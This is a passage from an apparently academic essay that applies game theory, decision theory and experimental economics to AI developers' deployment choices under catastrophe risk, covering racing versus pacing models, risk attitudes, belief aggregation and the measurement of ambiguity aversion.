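Developers may also respond to a shared catastrophe by trying to deploy first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Write p for the probability that deployment causes a catastrophe, G for the prize if it doesn't, L for the loss in a catastrophe, I for the cost of deploying, and S for the share of the prize that the loser of the race receives. Then

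leading is worth (1 − p)(1 − S)G − pL − I,

following is worth (1 − p)SG − pL.

The expected loss, pL, is the same in both lines, because a follower suffers from the leader's catastrophe as much as the leader does. It therefore cancels out when a player compares them. The player will want to lead whenever

(1 − p)(1 − 2S)G > I,

and the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

We can apply this to our developers, assuming that deployment costs nothing extra and the winner takes everything. C values deployment at −10.4. If its rival deploys instead, C gains nothing and still faces a 4% chance of losing 500, which it values at −20. C therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. B acts on the same 4%, so it compares the same two numbers and also deploys. D compares −10.725 with −20.625, and A compares 4.9 with −5. All four deploy, so an observer would see no sign that they disagree.

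Tan uses the term "suicide region" for prizes that are large enough to make a player want to lead but too small to make deployment worthwhile in itself. If deploying cost 1 unit, C would race for any prize above about 1.04 but would need a prize of about 21.9 to expect any gain. If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 500, the prize needed to expect a gain would rise to about 42.7, but C would still race for any prize above about 1.04. A worse catastrophe therefore leaves players just as willing to race but widens the range of prizes for which they race to deploy at an expected loss.

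This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way. If both players held back, C would get 0, which is better than the −10.4 from deploying. If C thinks the chance that its rival will deploy anyway is q, waiting is worth −20q, so C should deploy only if q is above 52%. Two copies of C that agreed about the danger of AI and had the same attitude to risk could still act differently if only one of them had a rival about to launch.

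The argument also assumes that C's deployment replaces the rival's. If the rival might still deploy afterwards and each model carried its own risk, C's deployment would add to the total risk and the losses would no longer cancel. Tan describes work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players choose before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first.

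Tan considers sharing the prize as one remedy. If the loser received half of it, leading and following would be worth the same before the cost of deploying, and no developer would have a reason to hurry. Another remedy is a penalty for unsafe deployment, which the follower would not pay. A penalty that applied only after extinction would deter nobody, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

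Fear of a catastrophe can even make a developer hurry. Suppose C believes that its own model has a 4% chance of causing one and its rival's has a 6% chance. Following is now worth −30, so C gains another 10 by deploying first. In Tan's model, this extra incentive, the "saviour premium", equals the loss multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more eager C is to deploy. An observer who took C's speed as a sign of confidence would be wrong. If two rivals each believe that their own model is safer, at least one is wrong, although both may have reasonable grounds.

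### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers with no wish to win may deploy too readily as a group. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the *unilateralist's curse*. Several people who want the best outcome each judge whether an action would do more good than harm. Any one of them can take the action alone, and the others can't undo it. Their judgments are imperfect and will vary, so the action goes ahead if the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea.

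Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 4%, so deployment is worth −10.4 to a risk-neutral developer. Each developer estimates this value without bias, but with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One developer working alone has about a 15% chance of concluding that it should deploy. The chance that at least one developer will do so rises to about 55% with five independent developers and about 80% with ten, even though each is as cautious and competent as the lone developer.

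The developer that deploys differs from the others in belief only because its error happened to be the most favorable to deployment. Observers can easily mistake this for a difference in values. Tan uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for the saviour premium, but the original problem doesn't require a race, a prize, or a developer that thinks it is safer than the rest.

A developer can partly protect itself by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. If four competent rivals have studied similar models and held back, its own optimistic estimate is probably too high. But this inference works only if the rivals hold back because of their beliefs, as C does and B does not. A therefore can't decide how far to revise its estimate until it knows whether it differs from the others in beliefs or in attitudes.

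### Racing and pacing

Players in Tan's model choose only when to deploy, and cannot get each other to slow down by slowing down themselves. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, also cannot influence each other this way. Each team chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the less care it has taken, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make the outcome more dangerous. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

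*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can watch each other and respond. Several heads of AI companies had publicly supported slower development, and the two economists ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Their model has two firms, and each continuously chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). A firm's *capability* is the total progress it has made, and the *frontier* is the leading firm's capability. A *safety threshold* represents how much capability the world can handle, which may grow through safety research, for example. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms can't influence.

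As long as the frontier is at or below the safety threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment. The *hazard*, or the rate at which disasters occur, is

λ₀ + φ(d),

where d is the distance between the frontier and the threshold. The term λ₀ allows the hazard to jump as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, and φ(d) starts at zero and never falls as the distance grows. Pausing doesn't remove the danger straight away, because the models that already exist remain dangerous until safety catches up.

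Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profits at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β and both are above zero. Progress therefore raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster ends the profits of both for good. Each firm maximizes its expected profits, discounted at a rate r. Neither is risk-averse, they know the same hazard, and neither counts any harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms did.

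Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In *racing*, both firms always develop at full speed. In *pacing*, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does. To summarize the danger, they use the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. There are then three regions:

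- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own behavior alone. Permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A firm at full speed gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than a firm that keeps pace with safety. If both firms race, the extra capability raises profits at a rate of only α − β, because each firm's progress lowers the other's profits. Both would therefore prefer to pace together once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up profits at the full rate α, so it will do this only at a higher hazard.

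In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, so the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. The table uses these settings and gives value in multiples of a firm's current rate of profit.

| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
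| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate what happens when a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will always race. The leader gets 0.3448 if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races, so it keeps racing. The same firm would slow down against a rival that would stop after catching up. Two pairs of firms with the same aims and the same beliefs about the hazard could therefore behave differently, one pair racing and the other pacing, only because the firms expected different things of their rivals.

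A higher discount rate makes racing easier to sustain and pacing harder, because the greatest dangers of a race come late. A company whose investors want quick returns could therefore race where a more patient one would not, even if both had the same beliefs about catastrophe and the same attitude to risk. Faster progress in safety favors pacing but doesn't guarantee it. When the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

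A firm's position can affect its behavior as much as its expectations do. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed until it catches up, which adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the frontier. The leader may slow down or pause while it waits. To an outsider, the leader would look cautious and the follower reckless, but each would act like the other if their positions were reversed.

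Greater danger can also make a firm speed up. Two equally advanced firms that are slightly above the safety threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because pausing would mean giving up a long period of growth while still exposed to a disaster. They have decided that it is too late for a pause to be worthwhile, but an observer might conclude that they have stopped worrying.

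A firm can respond to its rival only if it can see what the rival is doing. In another version of the model, each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period before it deploys the result, so a firm that cheats on a pacing arrangement can build a lead before its rival notices. With the settings above and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the threshold, pacing holds only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time, during which a cheating firm could gain a lead of about 0.3. Pacing fails however short the delay if the effective hazard is below 0.5, and holds however long the delay if it is 1 or more. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal work.

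This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose only once. A team that learns it is just behind has a reason to take less care, and no team can respond by slowing down or threatening to speed up. Tan expects that monitoring would calm a race while rivals were known to be far from success, but could make them speed up once one of them was close.

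These models leave out a great deal. Real companies don't know where the safety threshold is, they may disagree about the hazard, and there are more than two of them. But the models show that companies can act differently without having different beliefs about catastrophe or different attitudes to it. In spring 2026, Anthropic had the stronger model and held it back, while its rival released one. Two companies with the same estimate of the danger and the same willingness to accept it could have done that if the leader had less to gain from moving quickly and the follower needed to catch up. The comparison is loose, because Fudenberg and Koh model the speed of development, whereas Anthropic delayed a release. Still, inferring a developer's values or beliefs from its conduct requires knowing how far ahead it was and what it expected its rivals to do.

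## Whether an attitude to risk is a value

Even if an observer could rule out every strategic reason for B's refusal, it would still be unclear whether A and B differ in values. They hold the same belief about catastrophe and put the same value on each outcome, yet only A deploys. The remaining difference is in their attitudes to risk, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether an attitude to risk is a value, a separate kind of attitude, or a mistake.

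*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives an everyday example. Nate and Kate both think a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both put their chance of getting a table at 50%. Nate goes there anyway, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. If going without dinner has a value of zero, Nate's choice has the higher expected value for both of them. Has Kate made a mistake?

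### Aversion as a fact about outcomes

Orthodox economics holds that if Kate is rational, she must value the dinners differently from Nate. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* explains why, using a choice between a sure $50 and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing. Someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers the sure $50 must get more utility from the first $50 than from the second. Risk aversion is then the same thing as the *diminishing marginal utility* of money.

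On this view, if B minds the loss more than A does, then +10 and −500 are the wrong numbers for B's stakes, and B is expressing a value, much as D does. But if the numbers are right, B is making an error by turning down something worth +4.9.

Different stakes could explain B's refusal to deploy, but they can't explain B's whole rule. One example is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The first is between a sure $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If B values money in proportion to its amount and averages over the worst 25% of cases, it values the gamble at $960,000 and takes the sure million. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Both options pay nothing in the worst 25% of cases, so B is indifferent.

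No utilities for the three sums can produce both answers. Writing u for utility, B's first answer requires

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0).

But this inequality also implies that the 11% chance of $1 million is strictly better than the 10% chance of $5 million. An orthodox theorist who knew B's whole rule would have to call B irrational. The theorist would have to say the same of most people, who according to Buchak take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

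Ordinary caution about small sums is also hard to explain with diminishing marginal utility. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who, however rich or poor, would refuse a coin toss that loses $100 or gains $110. If this person maximizes expected utility and money has diminishing marginal utility for them, they must also refuse a coin toss that loses $1,000 or gains any sum at all, which hardly anyone would do.

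Some economists reply that utility is only a mathematical summary of choices, so it doesn't matter why someone makes them. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, object that we often want to explain a choice, or to give advice before someone makes it. They retell a story by Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves. He won't exchange it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him that he is risk-averse, and he replies that this is nonsense, because a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him. Someone else might refuse the same exchange because they hate gambling. Treating the two refusals as identical would make the question about B meaningless, because we want to know B's reason.

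### A separate part of rationality

Buchak argues that rational people settle three things for themselves, which are how much they value each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how far they will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. A *risk function*, r, represents the third. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)),

where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $25 to someone who values money in proportion to its amount.

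B's rule fits this formula exactly. Its risk function is 4p − 3 when p is above 75%, and zero otherwise. Deployment goes well with a probability of 0.99, so r is 0.96 and the value is

−500 + 0.96 × 510 = −10.4.

According to Buchak, a risk function describes a strategy for getting what one wants, such as securing something decent before trying for something excellent. It is neither a belief about how likely things are to go badly nor a desire for more or less risk. People can rationally adopt different strategies, just as they can rationally want different things. On this view B isn't making an error, but it isn't expressing a value either, if values are desires.

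B's attitude to risk is close to the limit of what Buchak permits. Buchak requires only that r never fall as p rises, and B meets that condition. B would fail a stricter condition, which Buchak mentions but doesn't impose, that r always rise with p, because B's r is zero for every probability up to 75%. B therefore sees no benefit in raising the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 70%, and would refuse a fair coin toss that could lose one unit or gain a billion.

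This is a good objection to expected shortfall as a rule for every decision, but not to caution about a 1% risk. A developer with the risk function p⁴ would value deployment at about −10.1, almost the same as B, and would still welcome any increase in the chance of success. Stefánsson (2018) also defends moderate risk aversion. He finds that the strongest argument that it is irrational depends on an assumption that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational should doubt.

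### A desire about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that someone can value money in proportion to its amount and still reasonably dislike risk. Unlike Buchak, they conclude that attitudes to risk are desires about how chances are distributed. Buchak describes desires as attitudes that we try to make the world fit, and a risk-averse person tries to make the world fit their dislike of risk by hedging, refusing bets and arranging to have something acceptable whatever happens.

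The orthodox view excludes such desires by assuming *chance neutrality*, the principle that once you know whether something happened, you shouldn't care how likely it was. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that this is a claim about what is worth caring about, and that consistency alone doesn't require it. For example, a developer might deploy a model with a 1% chance of disaster, see no disaster, and still regret having exposed the public to that chance. On their view, then, B is expressing a value.

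They add that people's attitudes to chance can depend on what is at stake. A professional gambler who cares only about average winnings in a casino may be extremely careful with his health. This is another reason to doubt that a lottery over money would reveal B's attitude to a catastrophe.

Their theory also covers ambiguity, which Buchak's formula doesn't. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails. Many people are equally confident of heads on each, but would pay more to bet on the fair coin. A bet on the fair coin is sure to give them an even chance of winning, while a bet on the other gives them either a sure win or no chance. If going from no chance to an even chance matters more to them than going from an even chance to certainty, they should prefer the fair coin.

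This has a strange consequence for B. Suppose that B values outcomes in proportion to their size and dislikes chances exactly as its risk function implies. If each deployment has a 1% chance of a random failure, B refuses. But suppose the model's training has already settled whether it will turn on its operators, and the 1% only measures B's ignorance. The chance of catastrophe is then either zero or one, so there is no intermediate chance for B to dislike. Deployment is worth

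0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = +4.9,

and B deploys. Most people would expect a cautious developer to hold back in both cases. Stefánsson and Bradley could reply that real people seldom value outcomes in proportion to their size, and that a developer might hold back in the second case because it minds the catastrophe itself more.

B already accepts the 1%, so neither Buchak nor Stefánsson and Bradley would try to correct B by showing it better forecasts. B's attitude therefore belongs with values when the question is whether more testing would end the disagreement, even if Buchak is right that the attitude isn't a desire.

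### How much evidence is enough

Values can also enter a dispute that seems to be only about evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They must therefore decide how probable a hypothesis has to be before they accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

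A safety team that has to declare a model "safe" or "not safe" is in the same position. If a good result has a value of 10 and a catastrophe has a value of −500, a risk-neutral team should say "safe" only when it is more than about 98% sure of avoiding a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a value of −5,000, the team needs to be about 99.8% sure. Two teams that are both 99% sure could reach opposite conclusions because they value a catastrophe differently. OpenAI also had to decide how much evidence was enough to rule out "Critical" when it rated GPT-5.5 as "High".

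The usual reply is that scientists can report a probability, such as 99%, instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and let whoever makes the decision weigh the consequences. This is good advice for AI developers, because a verdict of "safe" combines an estimate of how likely harm is with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and reporting a probability separates them. But someone still has to decide which test results to trust, when to stop testing and which model of the attacker to use, and a mistake in any of these decisions could cause harm.

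Later philosophers distinguish two roles that values could play here. A team can use its values to set the standard of proof, demanding more evidence because a mistake would be disastrous. It can also treat its values as evidence, as when it concludes that the model is safe because the team wants to launch it. Many who accept Rudner's argument defend only the first role. The second produces a mistaken belief unless the evidence happens to support the conclusion anyway.

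### Disagreement that survives discussion

If developers reported their probabilities honestly, they might be unable to keep disagreeing. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example of why. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Both know that few of the balls, say one in ten, are white. Someone asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two, and both answer 10%.

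Only a person who had drawn a white ball would answer 10%, since anyone else would say 90%. When they hear each other's answers, each realizes that the other also drew a white ball, and both estimates rise to 100%. An outsider who averaged the two answers would get 10%.

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same *prior*, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing a given body of evidence. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

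Suppose, for contradiction, that A and C have the same prior and it is common knowledge that A now says 1% and C says 4%. Each developer's private evidence divides the possible situations into groups, and the developer can't tell apart the situations within a group. Let M be the smallest set of situations that they commonly know to include the real one. M consists of whole groups from A's division, and A's probability is 1% in every one of them, because otherwise its estimate wouldn't be common knowledge. The prior probability of catastrophe within M is an average of A's probabilities across those groups, so it is 1%. The same argument using C's groups makes it 4%, which is a contradiction.

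If A and C keep disagreeing, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. They may have different priors, or one of them may be reasoning badly. Their estimates may also not be common knowledge, which is likely when a company that sells AI models has a commercial reason to announce a low figure. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, note that even people with the same prior can keep disagreeing if they don't fully know how the others interpret their information. Debates about AI catastrophe have changed few people's minds, which we would expect either if their priors differed or if they didn't trust each other.

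People with different priors can go on disagreeing indefinitely. If A and C agree about how strongly each new result counts for or against a catastrophe, C's odds will always be 4.125 times A's. Overwhelming evidence would bring both their probabilities close to 0% or 100%, where the difference hardly matters, but developers have to decide before they have such evidence. A disagreement that remains after everyone has seen the same evidence may therefore be about beliefs, even if it looks like one about values.

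### Whether a prior can be mistaken

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler say that tastes cannot be wrong but beliefs can. They don't think there is always an objective probability to discover, and they know of no objective way to measure the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year. But they also deny that such a probability is purely subjective, because people can sensibly debate it and try to persuade each other.

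Before testing a new model, AI developers already know something about earlier models, cyberattacks and industrial accidents. What they call a prior is mostly a conclusion from that evidence, and we can check whether the evidence supports it. If someone had no evidence at all, nothing could contradict their prior, but a prior of exactly zero would still be a bad idea because no later evidence could raise it.

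A prior can also be too exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who argues that a person who assigns a definite probability to every hypothesis is not giving evidence its due. On his view, if the evidence fits anything from 0.1% to 10%, A and C would both be wrong to settle on 1% and 4%, even though neither figure is too high or too low. Defenders of exact probabilities think that an ideal reasoner would always have one, and that people fall short only because their ability to calculate and introspect is limited.

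### Combining beliefs and values

A regulator or an industry body may have to make one decision for developers who disagree. A natural method is to average their beliefs, average their values and choose the option with the highest expected value. This method can violate the *Pareto principle*, a natural condition that requires the group to prefer one option to another if every member does.

Suppose developers E and F both gain 5 if deployment goes well. E thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and counts the loss as 1,000. F thinks the chance is 10% but counts the loss as only 20. Both are risk-neutral, and both want to deploy:

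E: 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = +4.0

F: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = +2.5.

Their average belief is 5.05% and their average loss is 510, so the group's value is

0.9495 × 5 − 0.0505 × 510 = −21.0,

and the group refuses what both members want. The table shows where the −21 comes from. It is the average of four values, one for each way of combining a developer's belief with a developer's loss.

| | Loss of 1,000 (E) | Loss of 20 (F) |
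|---|---|---|
| Belief of 0.1% (E) | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| Belief of 10% (F) | −95.5 | +2.5 |

Nobody holds the combination worth −95.5, but it dominates the average. Using equal weights hardly affects the result. If E's belief and E's loss get the same weight as each other, the group refuses to deploy whenever that weight is anywhere from 3% to 95%.

A more sophisticated average doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief its members all share and always satisfies the Pareto principle. They prove that the group's beliefs must then be those of one member, whom they call a dictator. Mongin reports a related theorem for people who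 follow Savage's theory. Under a weak form of the Pareto principle, the group must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities, and under a stronger form no rule works.

These results hold only if people differ in both beliefs and values. If developers have the same stakes, averaging their beliefs gives the average of their expected values, so it can't reverse a unanimous choice. The same is true of averaging their stakes if they have the same beliefs. A regulator would therefore have an easier task if it knew developers differed in only one of the two.

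Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* examines another way to avoid the conflict. This approach allows state-dependent utilities like D's, so the same result can be worth more in one state of the world, such as a catastrophe, than in another. The group could then add its members' expected values, here 4.0 and 2.5, and deploy. But if the utility of a result can vary without restriction between states, choices no longer determine anyone's probability, just as they could not distinguish C from D. The conflict disappears only because the group no longer has an identifiable belief.

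Mongin prefers to respond by questioning the Pareto principle. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life, and would welcome that. Others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, because people agree on the conclusion for conflicting reasons. He argues that it gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, though it gives no reason to refuse either.

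Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, turn this criticism into a rule. Their example is a duel between two gentlemen who each value winning at 1 and dying at −5. Both want to fight if each is at least 85% sure of winning. They require the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the options' probabilities. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's probabilities and its utilities are both weighted sums of its members'. Averaging is then legitimate. E and F disagree about the chance of catastrophe, so their agreement doesn't count against the −21.

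Their condition can still be too strong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses a problem called "complementary ignorance", in which people agree about a probability only because each lacks the others' information. This happens in Mongin's urn, where both people said 10% but their combined evidence supported 100%. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when people have imprecise beliefs, represented by sets of priors, a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes, even if they all have the same set.

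Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a more permissive test. It accepts a unanimous preference if everyone would still have that preference under some single shared belief, even one that nobody holds. The duel fails because no probability makes both men likely to win. E and F pass because E would deploy at any probability below about 0.5% and F at any below 20%, so a shared belief of 0.1% would justify both. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler also mention a stricter test, which requires everyone to gain under each person's belief. E and F fail it because deployment is worth −95.5 to E at F's probability of 10%.

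Before choosing between these rules, a regulator would need to know why E and F count the loss differently. If they expect the same catastrophe and E cares more about it, their loss figures reflect their values, and averaging the probabilities and losses separately gives −21. But E may expect a rare attack that destroys a great deal, and F a fairly common one that does limited damage. The loss figures are then part of their beliefs, and the regulator should average their whole forecasts. The result is a 0.05% chance of losing 1,000, a 5% chance of losing 20, and a gain of 5 otherwise, which is worth about +3.2.

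## Experiments that separate belief from attitude

Developers might slant their answers if a regulator asked them for their probabilities. Economists often prefer to infer beliefs from choices that earn or cost people money, and they have found several ways to keep attitudes from distorting the result. These methods work fairly well for stock prices and draws of colored balls, but they become less reliable when an event is very rare or matters a great deal to the person, and both conditions hold for an AI catastrophe.

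### Matching an event with a known chance

A person who gives a probability of 0.001 a weight of 0.01 in a decision doesn't necessarily think the event is ten times likelier than it is. Wakker, in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, uses this example to explain why weights inferred from choices are not pure beliefs. For an event A whose probability nobody has stated, Wakker splits the weight into two parts:

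W(A) = w(F(A)),

where W(A) is the weight the person gives the event, F(A) is a part that depends on belief, and w describes how the person weights known probabilities.

To measure F(A), an experimenter might offer someone a choice between €100 if it rains tomorrow and €100 if a wheel stops on a winning section. If she prefers the rain bet when the wheel has a 20% chance of winning, but prefers the wheel when it has a 40% chance, the experimenter tries chances in between until she has no preference. If that happens at 30%, then 30% is her *matching probability* for rain. The prize is the same in both bets, so it doesn't matter how much she values money. Her weighting of known chances cancels out too, because it applies equally to both sides of the comparison.

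We can similarly ask our developers which known chance of losing 500, with a gain of 10 otherwise, would be as bad as deployment. A and B both answer 1%, and C answers 4%, so the method correctly shows that B agrees with A about the danger and refuses to deploy for another reason. But D and the ambiguity-averse developer also answer 4%, although D believes the chance is 1% and the ambiguity-averse developer thinks it could be anything from 0% to 4%.

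Wakker recognizes that ambiguity makes belief harder to measure. When people bet on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, many have a matching probability below 50% for each color. Their beliefs about the two colors should add up to 100%, so their matching probabilities must reflect something besides belief, such as a dislike of unknown odds.

### Correcting for ambiguity

A simple check is to ask each developer about both sides of a bet. The developer first states what known chance of winning a prize would be as good as a bet that pays the same prize if a catastrophe happens. They then do the same for a bet that pays the prize if no catastrophe happens.

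| Developer | Prize if there is a catastrophe | Prize if there is none | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: believes 1%, risk-neutral | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| B: believes 1%, averages over the worst 25% | no single answer | 99% | – |
| Ambiguity-averse: 0% to 4% | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| C: believes 4%, risk-neutral | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| D: believes 1%, counts catastrophe 4.125 times | 4% | 96% | 100% |

The missing 4 percentage points show which developer is ambiguity-averse. B has no single answer to the first question because it places no value on any prize with a chance of 75% or less. Wakker excludes such cases by assuming that a higher chance always gets more weight. D passes the check but still looks like C because the check corrects for ambiguity but not for stakes.

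*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2016) extends the check to three events, exactly one of which must happen. Suppose a developer bets on how many times a new model will complete AISI's simulated attack in ten attempts. The developer's matching probabilities are 21% for three successes or fewer, 29% for four to seven, and 45% for eight or more. For bets on pairs of these events, they are 69% for four or more successes, 61% for anything outside four to seven, and 45% for seven or fewer.

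Someone who was neutral about ambiguity would have an average of 33.3% for the single events and 66.7% for the pairs, whatever their beliefs. Here the averages are 31.7% and 58.3%. Baillon and colleagues use the differences to calculate two indexes:

b = 1 − (average for pairs) − (average for single events) = 0.1

a = 1 − 3 × (average for pairs − average for single events) = 0.2.

The first index measures *ambiguity aversion*. The second measures *insensitivity*, a tendency to treat likely and unlikely events as if they were all closer to fifty-fifty. The experimenter can calculate both without knowing what the person believes.

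Baillon and colleagues wanted to measure attitudes, but we can also work back to the beliefs if we assume, as some of the models they discuss do, that matching probabilities rise in a straight line with belief:

matching probability = (a − b)/2 + (1 − a) × belief.

With these numbers, each matching probability is 5% plus four fifths of the developer's belief, so the developer believes the three results have chances of 20%, 30% and 50%.

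Baillon and colleagues had students in Rotterdam bet €20 on how the Amsterdam stock index would move during the session, and analyzed the answers of 99 of them. Some had only 25 seconds for each choice. The time limit did not change their ambiguity aversion, but it raised the insensitivity index from about 0.15 to 0.34. A safety team that estimates risks just before a launch might likewise distinguish less well between a small danger and a moderate one, without becoming any more or less cautious.

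Students may be a poor guide to people who run AI companies. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* reports survey evidence that people with higher insensitivity are less likely to own shares or a private business. Measuring developers' attitudes directly would be safer than using an average from students.

### Events as rare as a catastrophe

Insensitivity matters most when the probability is small. If the straight line above held even at very low probabilities, someone who believed that an event had a 1% chance would match it with 5.8%, and someone who believed 4% would match it with 8.2%. Both would seem to think the event much more likely than they do, and a fourfold difference in belief would look fairly minor.

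The line is also least reliable at such low probabilities. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the correction to any collection of events in which each possible outcome belongs to exactly half of the events, with a further balancing condition for measuring insensitivity. It recommends using events with probabilities between 5% and 95%, which excludes both A's belief of 1% and C's of 4%.

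Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, studied rarer events with 99 students. A bag held an unknown quantity of tickets, each with an unknown number from 1 to 200. Each student chose six numbers and then made bets on whether a ticket drawn from the bag would have one of them. Half the students could win €300, and the others received €300 at the start and could lose it.

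Someone who thought all numbers equally likely would have a matching probability of 0.5% for a single number, but most students gave a higher figure. They may have given rare events too much weight, or they may have chosen numbers they thought were likely. To separate these explanations, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu compared each student's answers with each other. If a student matches one number with 1% and a group of three others with 2%, she should match all four with 3%. Most students gave the group of four less than the sum of their separate answers, so they must have given rare events more weight separately than together. The sum exceeded the combined answer by a median of 0.15 to 0.45 percentage points when students could win money and 0.75 to 0.95 points when they could lose it. About a third of the students were close to neutral, and roughly a tenth had an excess of around 5 points.

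At the median, a student's matching probabilities for a rare event and its opposite still added up to almost exactly 100%, so a two-sided check would have detected little error. A developer who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance could likewise match it with 4% and its absence with 96%, and look just like C.

People's attitude to ambiguity also depends on whether they face a gain or a loss. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) ran two experiments with stock indexes and found that people tended to seek ambiguity when a gain was unlikely and to avoid it when a loss was unlikely. An AI catastrophe is an unlikely loss, so a developer's answers to questions about prizes may be a poor guide to how it treats the danger.

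### What lowers the price of an ambiguous bet

Li and Wilde (2021), in *Separating the Effects of Beliefs and Attitudes on Pricing under Ambiguity*, measured belief, risk attitude and ambiguity attitude in the same people. They told 102 participants in Frankfurt, mostly students, that an urn held 100 balls, each either white or black, and gave no other information about the mixture. A bet paid €3.75 if a ball drawn from the urn was white. Each participant did three things:

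1. guessed the number of white balls, with a reward of €2 for the exact number
2. stated the sure sum that was as good as the bet
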